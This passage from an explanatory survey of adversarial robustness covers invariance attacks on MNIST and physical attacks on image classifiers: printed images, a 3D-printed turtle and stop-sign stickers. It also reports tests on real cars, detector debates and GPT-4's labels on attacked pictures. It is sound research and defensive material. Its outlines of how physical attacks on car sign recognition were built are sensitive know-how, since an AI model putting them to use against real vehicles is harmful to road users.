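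Invalid pictures explain only part of the gap between networks and people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Most of the network's failures were on pictures that people could still label.

The study also weakens an argument from the section on proofs, which relied on Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes are much more than twice the budget apart. But an attack only has to produce an image that people would put in a different class, and that image doesn't have to be a photograph from the data set.

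### Models that miss real changes

The definition of robust accuracy allows a network to score above 92.7%, but the network would have to keep answering "horse" when people no longer see one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that digit classifiers already keep their original answer when people no longer see that digit.

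An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's prediction but not the true label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, a change within the budget that alters the true label but not the model's prediction. For each MNIST digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the one closest to the original, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

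Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Altered by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

These rates limit the robust accuracy of any classifier that always agrees with people. At a budget of 0.3, at least a fifth of digits can become a different digit, so such a classifier could score at most about 79%. The digit classifier in the section on measurement has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at that budget. It must therefore give the wrong answer, by human standards, on some altered version of roughly one digit in seven.

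Tramèr and colleagues tested another classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof correctly guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change within this budget, but alterations of that size often change the correct answer.

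Adversarial training made this problem worse. On the successful changes at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, but a network trained on PGD attacks at that budget never did. Models trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even training at budgets below 0.1 did some harm. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but not enough to match the undefended network.

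Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set contains few of the in-between shapes on which these models fail. Crude features can also predict the label very reliably in such a uniform dataset. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example. It is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under an attack of size 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

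The same error can occur with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, using an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was invisible. A classifier that keeps its label under every change of that size therefore mislabels the pineapple, but one that responds to all such changes can be fooled by noise. The team also proved that finding a distance measure that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task. No choice of norm or budget eliminates the error in general, although a small enough budget keeps it rare.

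### Printed pictures and 3D objects

The attacks described so far change pixel values in an image file. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier that gets its images from a camera has to alter the scene, and the printer, lighting and lens then change the picture further before it reaches the classifier.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the pictures automatically, and gave them to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. The table shows its accuracy at a budget of 16 levels, on about 100 randomly chosen pictures per row.

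| Attack | Attacked file | Photograph of attacked print | Photograph of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The third attack was the strongest on digital files but the weakest on photographed prints. Multi-step attacks rely on fine patterns, and printing and photographing destroy many of these. With a budget of 4 levels, the classifier correctly identified 75.8% of the photographed pictures altered by this attack, compared with 76.8% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had practically no effect.

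Kurakin and colleagues had not designed their attacks to survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment at budgets of 2 to 16 levels with attacks that take printing and photography into account. These attacks often reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero. The earlier failures therefore came from the method of attack and are not evidence that cameras protect a classifier.

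An attack on a solid object has to work from many angles as well. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) for this purpose, before its use against randomised defences. At each step, their program rendered the object in many random positions, distances and lights, and adjusted its surface colours to fool the network on average. They then made two objects with a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of each:

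| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered towards "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, altered towards "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The attackers had full access to the network, and nobody had trained it to resist attacks.

### Road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers are easy to see but resemble graffiti. The researchers computed the design by combining real photographs of the sign with simulated changes in brightness and position. They restricted the alterations to patches on the sign and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

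In a stationary test from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign and at angles of up to 60 degrees, one set of stickers fooled the classifier every time. Another set, shaped like the words "love" and "hate", fooled it from two thirds of the positions. The team then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the first set fooled the classifier in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

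The conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues built their own classifier, which covered only 17 kinds of sign, and cropped the sign out of each frame by hand. A car must first find the sign in the whole scene, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, using data that Eykholt's team had shared. Eykholt's team later extended its method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving.

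In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They focused on attacks that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, and prepared them on public sign-recognition models because carmakers don't publish theirs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

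The reproduced attacks worked about as well as published, or better, on the original research models, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the difference. An attack could work every time against one function of one car and fail on everything else, so success on research models didn't reliably predict either success or failure on a car.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to these cars' memory, which stores a detected sign until the car has driven past it. To hide a sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so an attack with a 10% chance at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues scored earlier hiding attacks this way, some success rates of 50%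 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

A classifier with no robust accuracy can still be part of a system that is fairly hard to attack. Nor does a robust classifier guarantee a secure system, because a car depends on more than its classifier. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described how a checkerboard pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made a self-driving system judge part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Repeated patterns such as fence stripes can cause similar distance errors without any attacker, and image classification scores don't measure these errors.

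### What attackers actually do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a realistic case in which an attacker needs the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing one. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone uploading a forbidden picture can crop it, add a border or choose a different picture, since nobody will compare it with an original.

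By their argument, the loss of clean accuracy is itself a security problem, because an attacker who can choose any picture can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong. Adversarial training has made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model weaker against this attacker, since it misclassifies 12.86% of unaltered test images, while good standard models misclassify less than 5%.

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, support the same view with cases from industry. They report that attackers mostly use simple, low-effort tactics against machine learning systems. For example, phishing pages got past a detector that judges pages by their appearance by using tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos. This kind of evidence is limited because a company can study only the attacks it notices, and subtle attacks are harder to notice. Attackers also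 have no reason to compute gradients as long as simpler methods work.

### Whether attacks at 8/255 are too easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard test is unrealistically strong. They built a simple detector that uses a Fourier transform to break a picture into coarse and fine patterns. The detector's classifier, an ordinary one, was trained to separate attacked pictures from clean ones by the strength of each pattern. They counted an attack as successful only if it both fooled the network and escaped the detector.

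Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, fooled their standard CIFAR-10 network on every picture, but one version of the detector they tested caught all the altered pictures. The same detector missed 42.67% of pictures altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack and 53.33% of those altered by DeepFool. Both of these attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network. AutoAttack was generally easier to detect on larger pictures. The researchers conclude that robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget is a poor guide to practical risk.

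The experiment shows that changes of 8/255 leave obvious traces, but it is much weaker evidence that detection makes a network safe. An attacker could switch to the Carlini-Wagner attack, against which this detector did little better than chance. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, the published scores also imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean ones, which is as large a loss as adversarial training often causes.

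Lorenz and colleagues also didn't design an attack against the detector and the network together. Earlier detectors did badly in such tests, and one that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined caught none of the altered images.

Defenders of the benchmark, including Carlini and colleagues, argue that resistance to small changes is a necessary test but not a sufficient one. This argument is convincing when the attacker supplies the image file, as with uploads to a website. It is weaker for cameras, because an attacker using stickers can't adjust each pixel by a few levels, and the car tests suggest that many changes that work in an image file are lost before they reach the classifier. The argument also assumes that the allowed changes are too small to alter the image's correct label. If they are larger, a higher score can mean a worse classifier, as it did on MNIST.

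### A vision-language model on the attacked pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues tested GPT-4, which gives a rough idea of how accurately a general vision-language model labels these pictures. Without special training for the task, it labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly, about 20 points below the average of the three people. If it labelled all the other pictures in the attacked test set correctly, it would score 85.31% overall, well above the specialised network's 73.71%.

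The two scores aren't comparable, because AutoAttack computed each change to fool the specialised network, and only changes that happened to transfer could also fool GPT-4. Measuring GPT-4's robust accuracy would require an attack on GPT-4 itself, so the 85.31% can't be taken as that figure.
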